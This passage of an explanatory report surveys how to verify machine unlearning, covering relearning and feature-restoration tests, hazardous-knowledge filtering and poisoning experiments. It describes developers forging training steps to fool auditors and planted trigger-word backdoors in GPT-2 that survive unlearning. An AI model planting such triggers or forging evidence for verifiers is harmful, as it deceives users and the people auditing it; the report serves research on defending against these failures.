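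Forging a single example in a large batch was harder to detect. The error was sometimes only about ten times the honest difference, and with one low-precision number format it was sometimes about the same size. But the developer has to forge every step in which the example appears, and the errors varied widely over training. They tended to be large when the network's loss on the example was still high, as it is early on.

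The verifier also needs to choose a threshold. For the digit-recognition network, honest repetition on the same type of chip gave differences of about 10⁻⁸, but one test across two types of chip gave a difference of 10⁻⁶. That is the same order of magnitude as the smallest forging errors that Thudi and colleagues reported, although the batch sizes differed. A threshold of 10⁻⁸ could therefore reject an honest developer who used a different type of chip, but raising it to 10⁻⁶ leaves more room for forgery.

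A developer might do better by inventing data instead of searching through existing examples. Suliman and colleagues show that infinitely many batches may produce the same update if their values can be any real numbers. But the values also have to make sense, such as whole-number brightness levels between 0 and 255 for a picture, and they conjecture that finding a valid batch may be computationally infeasible. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how rare suitable data points are. Under mild assumptions, the volume of the set of points whose gradient is within ε of a target shrinks in proportion to

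ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 20, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the set by a factor of 10 billion. Someone sampling ordinary data would almost never find such a point, and Dixit and colleagues argue that specially constructed ones would look unusual enough for statistical tests to detect.

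These replies weaken the claim that forging is a practical threat today, though the experiments used small networks and attacks may improve. They don't make it possible to verify unlearning from a finished model. Every proposed check requires the training log, the saved weights and the data, which supports the view that an auditor has to examine the procedure. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes doing this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private data behind it. Thudi and colleagues warn that verifying the calculation isn't enough by itself, because a developer could actually run the training step on the forged batch. An auditor would also need to know where the data came from.

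A developer who can choose among 18 recipes after unlearning can train several reference models and report the one closest to the unlearned model. To prevent this, the developer could commit to a recipe before unlearning, just as researchers can fix in advance their rule for choosing an unlearning method's settings.

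## Does matching the reference show that a capability is gone?

Suppose a developer commits to a recipe, trains a reference model with it, and then produces an unlearned model whose outputs match the reference's. Someone who only sends prompts to the two models can't tell them apart, but training both further might expose a difference, because weights can hold information that doesn't show up in outputs. Golatkar and colleagues found an early sign of this in face-recognition networks. Their unlearned networks matched the retrained networks' error rates but relearned the removed face very quickly. Error rates are a coarse measure, though, and perhaps a closer match would have removed the difference.

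### Copying a model that never learned Korean

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025; not the Lee and colleagues who built MUSE) tested whether matching the reference shows that a capability is gone, using an almost perfect match. They use "reference model" for the original model and "oracle" for what this report calls the reference model, the one trained without the forget set.

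The original language model had 100 million parameters and trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The reference had the same architecture but trained only on the English. In a second experiment, with 300 million parameters, the original learned all four operations of arithmetic. The reference learned only addition and subtraction, with extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

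They then trained the original to copy the reference by reducing the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities on both the retained and the forgotten material. As a control, they trained a randomly initialized model the same way. The divergence from the reference fell almost to zero for both trained models, so both behaved on Korean text like a model that had never learned the language.

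Finally, they trained both copies and the reference on the forget set for 500 steps. In the language experiment, this was about 8 million tokens, less than 1 per cent of the Korean text the original had trained on. The copy made from the original relearned much faster than the reference, while the copy made from random weights took about as long as the reference. This pattern held in both experiments and at all ten learning rates they tried.

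The second copy rules out two other explanations for the difference in relearning speed. Both copies processed Korean text while learning to imitate the reference, so this exposure can't explain why only one relearned quickly. The reference had also trained on half as many tokens as the original, which might have made it a slower learner in general, but the copy made from random weights had trained on about as many tokens as the original and was still slow. The two copies differed only in their starting weights, so the original's weights must have contained something useful for Korean that learning to copy the reference's outputs did not erase.

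These models were tiny, and in the language experiment the forget set was half of the training data. The results might differ for a narrower body of knowledge in a larger model. Still, most unlearning methods adjust a model's outputs without a reference to copy, so they are unlikely to do better than a method that trains the model to match one.

### Damaging the weights and repairing them

Lee, Foote and colleagues also trained randomly initialised students to copy an unlearned model instead of a reference. They used three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every token equal probability on the text to be forgotten. The unlearned models relearned quickly. The students relearned much more slowly, and some were nearly as slow as the reference.

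These students also show that a capability can be gone even when the outputs don't match the reference's. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean text from 3.5 to about 12.4 by making the model treat almost every token as equally likely. A model trained only on English would probably still favour some tokens over others. A student that copies MaxEnt's outputs would therefore score badly on a measure like FADE, even though it resists relearning.

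Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which destroys only part of what is in the weights:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old weights to destroy and β sets the size of the noise. If α is 0, the model doesn't change, and if both are 1, it starts again from random weights. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20, plus 0.06 times a random number. The damaged model then learns to copy the unlearned one, usually until it regains 95 per cent of its performance on the retain set.

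More damage made the models more resistant to relearning but required more repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. That is a modest saving for a developer who already knows which documents to leave out. UNDO's larger advantage is that it needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

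The results were weaker on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, relearned the material more slowly after UNDO, but its MMLU score fell by an average of 4.88 per cent, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as was used in pretraining. They also had no Gemma model trained without the hazardous material, so they couldn't measure how close UNDO came to removing that knowledge.

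### Recovery without the forgotten data

Any capable model will learn Korean if it trains on enough Korean, so a relearning test must give the reference the same further training as the unlearned model. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) say that after this training, the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set should be no higher than the reference's. If the training includes some examples from the forget set, they score the models only on the others.

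In one test, researchers made small image classifiers forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. A network retrained without these pictures classified slightly less than half of them correctly, and several unlearning methods brought accuracy down to about that level. The researchers then trained all the networks a little more on the retain set, which included none of the forgotten pictures. For several methods, including SCRUB, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100 per cent, while the retrained network's accuracy stayed almost the same. This is stronger evidence than relearning speed that the capability remained after unlearning, because the further training could not have taught the networks what they recovered.

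The test works only when the reference does badly on the forget set. On typical or randomly chosen pictures, the retrained network was already almost perfect, so there was nothing left to recover.

Networks whose weights had stayed close to the original's tended to recover most easily. This fits the results from UNDO. Training on outputs can move the weights to a nearby setting where the capability no longer shows, and a little more training can undo the change. Siddiqui and colleagues made networks more resistant to recovery by adding noise to the weights or pushing them away from the original's, but the networks lost some accuracy on new pictures.

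Recovery of a forgotten class is easy to misread without a reference model. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), one attack raised accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class to as much as 65.3 per cent in networks unlearned with SCRUB. The same attack reached as much as 89.4 per cent in networks retrained without the class, so recovery does not by itself show that the unlearned networks had kept it. How unlearned models compare with the reference can also depend on the data. In *UNO* (2025), after the same further training, unlearned image generators produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained generator did on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces.

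### Looking inside the network

Relearning tests can show that something remains, but not where. As an extreme case, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, trained only the last layer of a classifier to imitate the original network with the forgotten class ruled out. This took 6.2 seconds, yet the resulting model beat five established methods on a membership inference test and came second on a comparison of its outputs with a retrained network's.

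They then froze the earlier layers of several unlearned networks and trained a new last layer for each on 2 per cent of the data. The retrained network recognised at most 41 per cent of new pictures from the forgotten class, while networks unlearned with three established methods recognised more than 82 per cent. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, likewise attribute much of the apparent success of unlearning to a mismatch between a network's internal features and the last layer that uses them.

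Suppose, for example, that a network represents each picture by two numbers and its last layer adds them. The representations (2, 3) and (7, −2) both give 5, so they can't be told apart from the output. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove a general version by changing the representation of every forgotten picture by an amount that the last layer cancels out. The proof shows only that such models can exist, so they also looked for mismatches in real ones.

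They made networks forget the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 and trained ten reference networks with different seeds. They compared networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks treat the same pictures as similar to each other. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Pairs of references scored between 0.78 and 0.84 on the forgotten pictures. This range is the noise floor that Khan and colleagues lacked when they compared activations with a single reference. An eleventh retrained network scored within the range, while the networks produced by all seven unlearning methods scored below it.

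Yong and colleagues also trained a new last layer on each frozen network, this time using all the data, and ran a relearning test with five pictures of aeroplanes. The table gives results for the retrained networks and four of the methods, all of which had brought accuracy on aeroplanes to about zero:

| Network | CKA with references | Aeroplanes recognised with a new last layer | Epochs to relearn aeroplanes | Accuracy on other classes after relearning |
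|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.80 | 45% | 44–48 (7 of 10 networks) | 36–58% |
| SSD | 0.60 | 70% | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 70% | 15–16 (2 of 3) | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 46% | 4–5 (3 of 3) | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 75% | Never (0 of 3) | – |

SSD and POUR-D failed most clearly, because they relearned aeroplanes sooner than the references and remained better at everything else. SCRUB's fast recovery means little, since a network that labels every picture an aeroplane would also get all the aeroplanes right and everything else wrong. Amnesiac was the least similar to the references internally, and with a new last layer it could easily pick out the aeroplanes, but it never relearned them within the time allowed. Internal differences from the references are therefore a reason to look for a leftover capability, but they don't prove that one can be recovered.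 Three runs per method are too few to say much about how often recovery happens.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, use a stricter standard. They define deletion as removing a class's features from every layer, and suppression as leaving them in the middle layers but hiding them at the output. They tested 12 unlearning methods on a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tuned on a smaller one. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into simpler features, to find the features that marked the forgotten class. They then put the original network's values for those features into the unlearned network. If the unlearned network recognised the class again, they counted this as suppression.

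Most methods failed, including retraining. On CIFAR-10, the retrained network's accuracy on birds rose from 0 to between 95.7 and 99.6 per cent, depending on the layer. Retraining had repeated only the fine-tuning, so the network kept the features for birds that it had learned in pretraining. By Jang and colleagues' definition, it had only suppressed the class.

The restoration test may exaggerate what remains, because it imports information from the original network and amplifies it:

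restored value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

If a feature has the value 3 in the original network and 1 in the unlearned one, the test sets it to 21. A network that outputs "bird" in response to such a strong signal may not itself have kept much information about birds. A good result is ambiguous too. Accuracy stayed at 0 for EU-K, which retrains the last few layers from scratch and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Those earlier layers may still contain the old features, even though the retrained layers can't use them.

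### Planted behaviour

Researchers often can't predict how a reference will behave until they have trained it. They can avoid this problem by planting a behaviour that could come only from the forget set. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, did this in four steps:

1. Alter a small share of the training examples, between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent.
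2. Train a model on the altered data and confirm that it shows the planted effect.
3. Apply an unlearning method, with all the altered examples as the forget set.
4. Measure the effect again.

Some of the alterations made an image classifier mislabel particular pictures or lowered its overall accuracy. Others made GPT-2, an early language model, give an attacker's chosen answer whenever a film review contained a trigger word. The subtlest alteration added random noise to the examples, and a later test measured whether the model's gradients were correlated with that noise. The correlation averages zero in a model that never trained on the noise, so the target is known without a reference model.

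None of the eight methods removed every kind of poison, though each could use up to 10 per cent of the original training compute. Training further on clean data repaired most of the general damage, raising accuracy from 69.6 to 86.7 per cent in the worst case, compared with 89.2 for a retrained network, but it usually left the targeted behaviours in place. Most methods did well on a standard membership inference test, even when the noise test still showed traces of the forget set.

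A trigger word that still works changes the model's outputs, but a test on ordinary inputs would miss it. A model could match its reference on 10,000 ordinary reviews and still give the attacker's answer to every review that contains the trigger. However, planted behaviours may be unusually hard to remove, so a method that fails to remove them might still work on ordinary data. In simple regression models, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that poisoned examples moved the weights further than ordinary examples did, and in directions that training on clean data barely affects.

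### Which match does "removed" require?

If removing a capability means that nobody can get it back more easily than from a model that never had it, the unlearned model must respond to further training as the reference does. This includes matching the reference's outputs before any further training begins, but the Korean experiment showed that matching outputs isn't enough. Matching representations would be strong evidence of removal, but the definition probably doesn't require it, because some internal differences may not affect what a model can relearn. Researchers can try only some kinds of further training, and they disagree about what relearning speed proves about hazardous knowledge.

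There is a good case for requiring only matching outputs when nobody can alter the model. People who can only send prompts are limited to the model's outputs, so two models that give the same distribution of answers to every prompt are equally useful and equally dangerous to them, whatever their weights contain. This includes prompts that try to teach the model something. Yong and colleagues accept that output measures remain useful when evaluators can't look inside a model, and the attacks that Siddiqui and colleagues describe require access to the weights.

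To show that a capability is gone, the match would have to cover every prompt, and current methods fall far short of that. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports that a simple classifier could detect from a language model's outputs, with over 90 per cent accuracy, whether the model had been through unlearning. Traces appeared even in answers to prompts unrelated to the forgotten material.

The weights would also have to stay fixed. Anyone can alter a model whose weights are public, some companies let customers fine-tune models whose weights are private, and developers train their own models further. The aeroplane pictures came back after more training on retained data, though nobody was trying to recover them. In language models, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on text with similar sentence structure to the forgotten text restored more of it than training on text about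 the same topic. A routine update could therefore bring back a capability that no prompt could reach before. A developer who relies on matching outputs would need to repeat the comparison after every update.

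## Can a model lack the data and still have the capability?

An unlearned model identical to its reference, even in its weights, would keep whatever the reference can do. A developer who wants to remove a capability therefore needs to know whether the reference lacks it. In Golatkar and colleagues' face experiments, the retrained network still recognised most of a celebrity's removed pictures when other pictures of that celebrity stayed in the training data. This isn't very surprising, because pictures of one face are close substitutes for each other. It seems much harder for a model to reproduce a passage of text word for word without having trained on it.

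### Completing deleted text

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by training reference models from scratch. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. The experiment had four steps:

1. Take the first 50 tokens of every training document, show the model the first 25, and check whether it produces the other 25 exactly when it picks the most probable token each time.
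2. Collect the texts that pass. There were 151,598.
3. Delete every 50-token stretch of the training data that shares an n-gram, meaning a run of n consecutive tokens, with any of those texts.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining data and test it on the collected texts.

Setting n = 50 removes only exact copies of a collected text, while n = 5 also removes any stretch that shares five consecutive tokens with one.

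| n | Training tokens kept | Texts the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 69.1% | 1.1% |

Without any exact copies in its training data, the new model could still recite about 60,000 of the texts. Models with between 304 million and 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results, completing 40 to 48 per cent with n = 50 and 1 to 2 per cent with n = 5.

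Many of these texts had near-duplicates that the overlap rule missed. For a passage from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, the training data still contained one copy that spelled "State" with a small s and another that replaced a few words with an ellipsis. Other texts came from templates. A genealogy site, for example, uses the same questions for every surname, so a model trained on the pages for other families can fill in the page for the McSweeneys. Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for close variants of six randomly chosen texts and found some for all six. The search was too resource-intensive to repeat for many more.

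The other explanation is that some texts are predictable from general knowledge. With n = 5, the surviving texts included the alphabet, the ten times table and lists of weekdays with their dates. One prompt gave the terms of office of George Washington and John Adams. The new model continued with the correct dates for Jefferson and Madison, which it had presumably learned from pages that worded them differently. As the filter became stricter, a model trained on entirely separate web pages could also complete a larger share of the surviving texts.

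The 40 per cent figure mostly shows that an exact-match rule picks too small a forget set. The 1.1 per cent figure is a better estimate of what a model can reproduce without a text or its close copies. Most of the texts it can reproduce are trivial, and Liu and colleagues found none that required creative generalisation. Part of the drop from 100 per cent may also come from the change of training run. Liu and colleagues chose the texts by testing one model, and a second model trained on the same data would probably fail to reproduce some of them.

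They also showed that someone could exploit the overlap rule deliberately. They took a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that was too recent for the models to have trained on, and made many versions of it with about half the tokens replaced by random ones. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with half a billion parameters completed the post word for word. A developer who searched the fine-tuning data for long matching passages would have found almost nothing to delete.

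### The deletion floor

Materials scientists have a name for the error that a retrained model makes on a record it never trained on. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, call it the deletion floor:

deletion floor = average loss on the deleted record, over the models that Train(R) produces

Their models predict a crystal's formation energy, the energy change when the crystal forms from its elements. Many crystals have close relatives in which one element takes another's place in the same lattice. If a relative stays in the training data, then

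error on the deleted crystal ≤ error on the relative + difference between the two predictions + difference between the two true values

For example, a retrained model might be wrong by 0.02 electronvolts per atom on the relative. If its predictions for the two crystals differ by 0.03 and the true values differ by 0.04, its error on the deleted crystal is at most 0.09, the sum of these three differences. The floor is therefore low whenever the model fits the relative well, the model predicts similar energies for similar crystals, and the two crystals have similar true energies.

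A model can still predict a deleted point well if one similar point remains in its training data. In a test on artificial data, Polat and colleagues deleted one point from a group of similar points and retrained. When no similar points remained, the median squared error on the deleted point was 33 per cent of the original model's usual test error. With one left it was 4 per cent, and with fifteen left it was 2 per cent. Larger groups also made the whole dataset larger, but the error on isolated points stayed higher throughout, so the similar points probably account for much of the improvement.

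Where the floor is low, accurate prediction after deletion is correct behaviour. Polat and colleagues used 200 deletion requests from a database of 44,344 real crystals to compare several unlearning methods with exact retraining. Before any unlearning, the original model's squared error on the deleted crystals was typically 0.93 times the floor. Gradient ascent moved the model much further from retraining, raising that error to 3.1 times the floor and making the model 8 per cent worse on test crystals.

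They also work out how far the two goals conflict. With δ = 0, the ε definition from the NeurIPS competition implies that

average loss after unlearning ≤ e^ε × deletion floor

for any loss that can't be negative. If the floor is 0.1 and a developer wants a loss of 0.5, e^ε must be at least 5, so ε must be at least 1.6. No method can stay close to the reference and also make the model bad at something the reference does well.

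A record can still influence a model when the floor is low. Polat and colleagues compared two models on the same 200 crystals. The more flexible model had the lower floor for 132 of them, but deleting the record changed its prediction more for 172. A model can predict a crystal well with or without its record and still give slightly different answers. These were simple regression models, and their preprocessing still included the deleted records, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about language models. But the inequality about relatives applies to any model that predicts a number.

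### Observed and latent information

A capability usually depends on many records, and some of them may not mention it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of information people may want to remove. Observed information is what a developer explicitly gives the model in training, such as a document or a phone number in that document. Latent information is absent from the training data, but a user can get it from the trained model because the model has learned patterns that imply it. Retraining without F removes only observed information directly.

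In one of their examples, one training document mentions that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another mentions that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. If a third document states this outright, deleting it still leaves both premises. To prevent the inference, the developer would also have to delete one of the premises, although neither mentions Carlos being in Philadelphia. If the same conclusion follows from any of five separate pairs of documents, the developer has to delete at least one document from each pair, and a search for the conclusion won't find any of them.

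Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw a recognisable Mickey because the data includes people's own photographs from places like Disney World. A developer could delete those photographs too, but it is hard to decide how much to remove. To stop a model from drawing Spider-Man, a developer could delete the official pictures but miss photographs of Halloween costumes, or delete everything about comic books and spiders and lose far more than intended.

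GPT-2's French shows that a model may need very little data to acquire a capability. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web pages after filtering out those that weren't in English (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). About 10 megabytes of French remained in 40 gigabytes of text, or one part in 4,000. Some of it was in English articles that quoted a French phrase and translated it, such as one in which a speaker prefers the word "parfum" to "perfume". The model still learned basic French, and Rathi and Radford describe how researchers could elicit it with suitable prompts.

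These scraps were in GPT-2's training data, so it did not learn French from English alone. But a developer who had filtered out the French pages and trained a reference model on the rest would have described it as having no French data, even though it would have had some ability in French. Such scraps are common in other training sets too. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) examined the training data of PaLM, a Google language model, and found that 1.4 per cent of the natural-language examples were bilingual. They included more than 30 million translation pairs, and this accidental exposure partly explained how well smaller models translated.

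Rathi and Radford's token-level filtering can remove stray fragments, such as a French phrase in an English article, and keep the surrounding text. But no filter can detect latent information, because no token contains it. Bogen and colleagues point out that a school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. Each lesson is harmless by itself, and deleting them all would remove most of a model's knowledge of chemistry.

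### When the reference keeps the capability

Whether a match with the reference counts as success depends on the goal:

| Reference model | Unlearned model | Goal: delete the data | Goal: remove the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | Has it | Consistent with success | Failure |
| Has the capability | Lacks it | Failure | Possible success |
| Lacks the capability | Lacks it | Consistent with success | Possible success |
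| Lacks the capability | Has it | Failure | Failure |

The entries are worded cautiously because matching the reference on one capability doesn't establish retrain equivalence, and a model that seems to lack a capability may only be suppressing it. It may also be able to use hazardous text supplied in the prompt. The goals of deleting data and removing the capability conflict only in the first two rows, where the reference has the capability. In those rows, a model that matches the reference perfectly satisfies a request to delete data but still has the capability.

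The first row may be acceptable for a patient who withdraws her medical record. The model might still guess her illness from her age and address because it trained on the records of similar patients who consented. Bogen and colleagues say this may not matter if her complaint was that a company used her record without permission. It could matter under other rules, such as those in California, where privacy regulators treat inferences about a person as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of that person.

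If the reference model keeps the capability, that doesn't prove F was irrelevant to it either. A company accused of copying an artist's work might retrain without that work and argue that it made no difference because the new model produces similar pictures. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because other copies of the work, or pictures derived from it, may still be in the training data.

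A developer who wants to remove the capability can enlarge the forget set until the reference model lacks it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definitions. It uses "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing the behaviour they represent. For unlearning, the right reference is a model trained without any example of the behaviour, even if the developer can give the unlearning method only a few examples. The two goals coincide when the examples supplied include every instance of the behaviour in the training data.

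This is a better target for capability removal, but it has two weaknesses. First, Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody may be able to list every example of a behaviour. Second, even with a complete list, the reference may still have the behaviour. The diagram that illustrates their definition assumes that a model trained without any examples of a behaviour gets it wrong, but that assumption can fail when the remaining data contains latent information. If every document that states where Carlos will be on Thursday is deleted, the model can still infer it from the documents about the party and Susan's city.

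The developer would therefore have to choose F by retraining the model, testing it for the capability, and deleting more data and retraining if the capability remains. Each round takes another full training run, and later rounds may remove little of the capability for the amount of data they delete. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, moving from n = 10 to n = 5 deleted another 29 per cent of the training tokens but reduced the share of completed texts only from 2.6 to 1.1 per cent. To match the resulting reference, an unlearned model would also have to lose everything else it could learn only from the deleted text.

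## Does the standard work for hazardous capabilities?

Enlarging the forget set until the reference lacks a capability works only if someone can identify what belongs in the set. A patient who withdraws her medical record can point to it, but people who worry about hazardous capabilities start with something a model shouldn't help anyone do. In 2025, for example, Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific background to obtain or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Deep Ignorance* quotes this statement and similar ones from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. None of these statements refers to a training document, so none determines a forget set or a reference model.

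### Policies and forget sets

Someone therefore has to decide which knowledge counts as part of a hazard. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget how to make bombs should lose only step-by-step instructions or also much of chemistry. The same problem arises even for harmless facts. A developer who wants a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France must decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital.

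Even if a developer settled these questions and drew up a list of documents, a ban on helping with bombs would succeed only if the model didn't help with bombs, regardless of what a retrained model would do. Yoon and colleagues would therefore reserve "machine unlearning" for retrain equivalence with a precisely specified forget set. They rename the other methods according to what they do. Gradient ascent and NPO are suppression because they make certain outputs less likely. RMU is obfuscation because it distorts a model's internal representations. Replacing facts is editing, and teaching refusals is a kind of alignment.

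On this view, WMDP measures suppression. The benchmark includes documents for removal methods to train against (24,453 of them for biology), but these are only a sample of the texts on a subject, and a model could have learned the same things from many others. Even "suppression" may be too strong a term, since accuracy on the multiple-choice questions falls in the same way whether a method has hidden the knowledge, removed it or damaged the model.

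*Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of WMDP's biology questions right, when random guessing would get 25. A model could score 46 this way without any knowledge of biology, so a method that lowers the score to 25 may have removed something other than biology. *Deep Ignorance* therefore uses two stricter versions. One removes the questions that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other scores each answer separately, so the model can't compare them. Both versions still test factual knowledge related to biological threats, and carrying out an attack may require quite different skills.

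Yoon and colleagues answer five objections to their proposal. Two of them, that non-disclosure is often enough and that retraining a frontier model is infeasible, came up earlier. A third is that policy-driven removal fits the ordinary meaning of "forget", is useful, and doesn't require the training data. They agree that it is useful, but don't want one word to cover two different guarantees. A fourth is that one could keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term and distinguish data unlearning from behaviour unlearning. They call this a reasonable compromise if each label has its own guarantee and baseline.

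The remaining objection is that a retrained model may be the wrong target, because it can invent answers or have learned the forgotten facts from other sources. Yoon and colleagues reply that unlearning isn't meant to guarantee accurate answers or to stop a model from answering. Requiring a model to withhold what it could have learned from authorised data is a policy choice that needs a different baseline. Hazardous capabilities usually call for this requirement, but the paper doesn't provide a baseline for it.

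Its idea of a derived capability is more helpful. This is a skill that a model gained from F but can use well beyond the examples in F. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to remove their influence. The model could refuse every problem in that collection and still be better at mathematics for having trained on it. Yoon and colleagues recommend testing such skills on new problems and comparing the results with the reference model's. The same advice applies to hazards, because a model's failure on the questions someone trained it to fail is weak evidence of how it would perform on related tasks.

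A hazardous capability, though, may come from documents that nobody would think to put in F. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists two unsolved questions: whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved, and how much of that data it would take.

### A model that never read the flagged text

Researchers can get fairly close to a reference model by filtering out hazardous text before pretraining. The resulting model is a true reference for training without the documents that the filter flags. How well it also serves as a reference for a model without the hazardous capability depends on how accurately the filter identifies hazardous text.

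*Deep Ignorance*, which used models with 6.9 billion parameters, is the largest public test of this on knowledge related to biological threats. The researchers had a language model extract key terms from WMDP's biology documents, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. The strong filter removed everything flagged, about 8 per cent of pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

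This rule is crude. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has 98 per cent recall and 44 per cent precision, so it caught almost all of the targeted material, but more than half of what it removed was something else. The filtered model therefore partly reflects the removal of a lot of ordinary biology. The key terms also came from the same collection as the benchmark, so the filter probably fits the benchmark better than it would fit a real hazard.

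The unfiltered model reached about 50 per cent on the original WMDP biology questions, which is where the researchers stopped. The filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model on both stricter versions, and close to chance when they had to judge each answer separately. They did no worse on general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

The same experiments compare filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking scored slightly lower than filtering on the multiple-choice version and slightly higher on the other. *Deep Ignorance* counts lower scores as better throughout, so it treats the first gap as an advantage of circuit breaking. Under retrain equivalence, with the filtered models as the reference, both gaps are errors.

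The two approaches differed much more after further training. When the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change. They then trained the models on WMDP's own biology documents for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, roughly 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards, which usually failed within a few hundred steps.

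### Answers in the prompt

A model that has never read about a subject can still use information about it supplied in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that another model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was asked with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking mostly didn't, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied text.

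The filtered models' behavior meets the standard of retrain equivalence, since a model trained without F should be able to use F when someone pastes it into a prompt. For someone trying to limit a hazard, this ability is a serious gap because many models can now search the web, though it is less clear how serious. The researchers wrote the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them with the abstract in hand, so a good score shows little more than reading comprehension. They also point out that anyone with a search tool could look the material up without a model. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that experts search their own field better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

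Filtering also seems to suit some hazards better than others. According to Casper and colleagues, it has worked for knowledge of whole scientific or technical fields, but not for toxicity, willingness to comply with harmful requests, or some narrower scientific topics. They consider it an open question whether filtering works for skills such as hacking, where attack and defence draw on much of the same knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* offers a plausible explanation for part of this pattern. Precise facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can keep them out, but toxicity and compliance require no precise knowledge, and a model can learn them from almost anywhere in its training data. If that is right, a reference model trained without toxic text could easily still be toxic, and matching it would achieve little.

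### Two references for one subject

How much a filtered model lacks depends heavily on whether the filter removes whole documents or individual tokens. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping neighbouring subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in because they couldn't train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, removing whole documents worsened predictions of medical text as much as cutting training compute about 30-fold, and replacing medical tokens with a placeholder worsened them as much as cutting it more than 7,000-fold. Both numbers grew with model size.

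The larger number, a 7,000-fold slowdown, needs some caution. If training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so a model with 1.8 billion parameters takes about 870 times as much compute as one with 61 million. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with only about 20 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the series, so the figure seems to rely on extrapolation. It also compares text predictions, which the placeholders directly interfere with.

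Tests that interfere less support the same conclusion. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They lost little or nothing on other subjects, apart from a small loss in biology with token filtering. On open-ended health questions, token-filtered models answered correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One said that a bone cyst was a type of bacteria. Document filtering had a milder effect on these answers.

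So "a model without medicine" has at least two possible references, and they differ more than 200-fold on the compute measure. An unlearned model that matched one would be far from the other. A developer removing a hazardous capability can therefore make the target easier or harder to reach just by choosing the filter. This choice wouldn't arise with a patient's record, because the request specifies what to remove.

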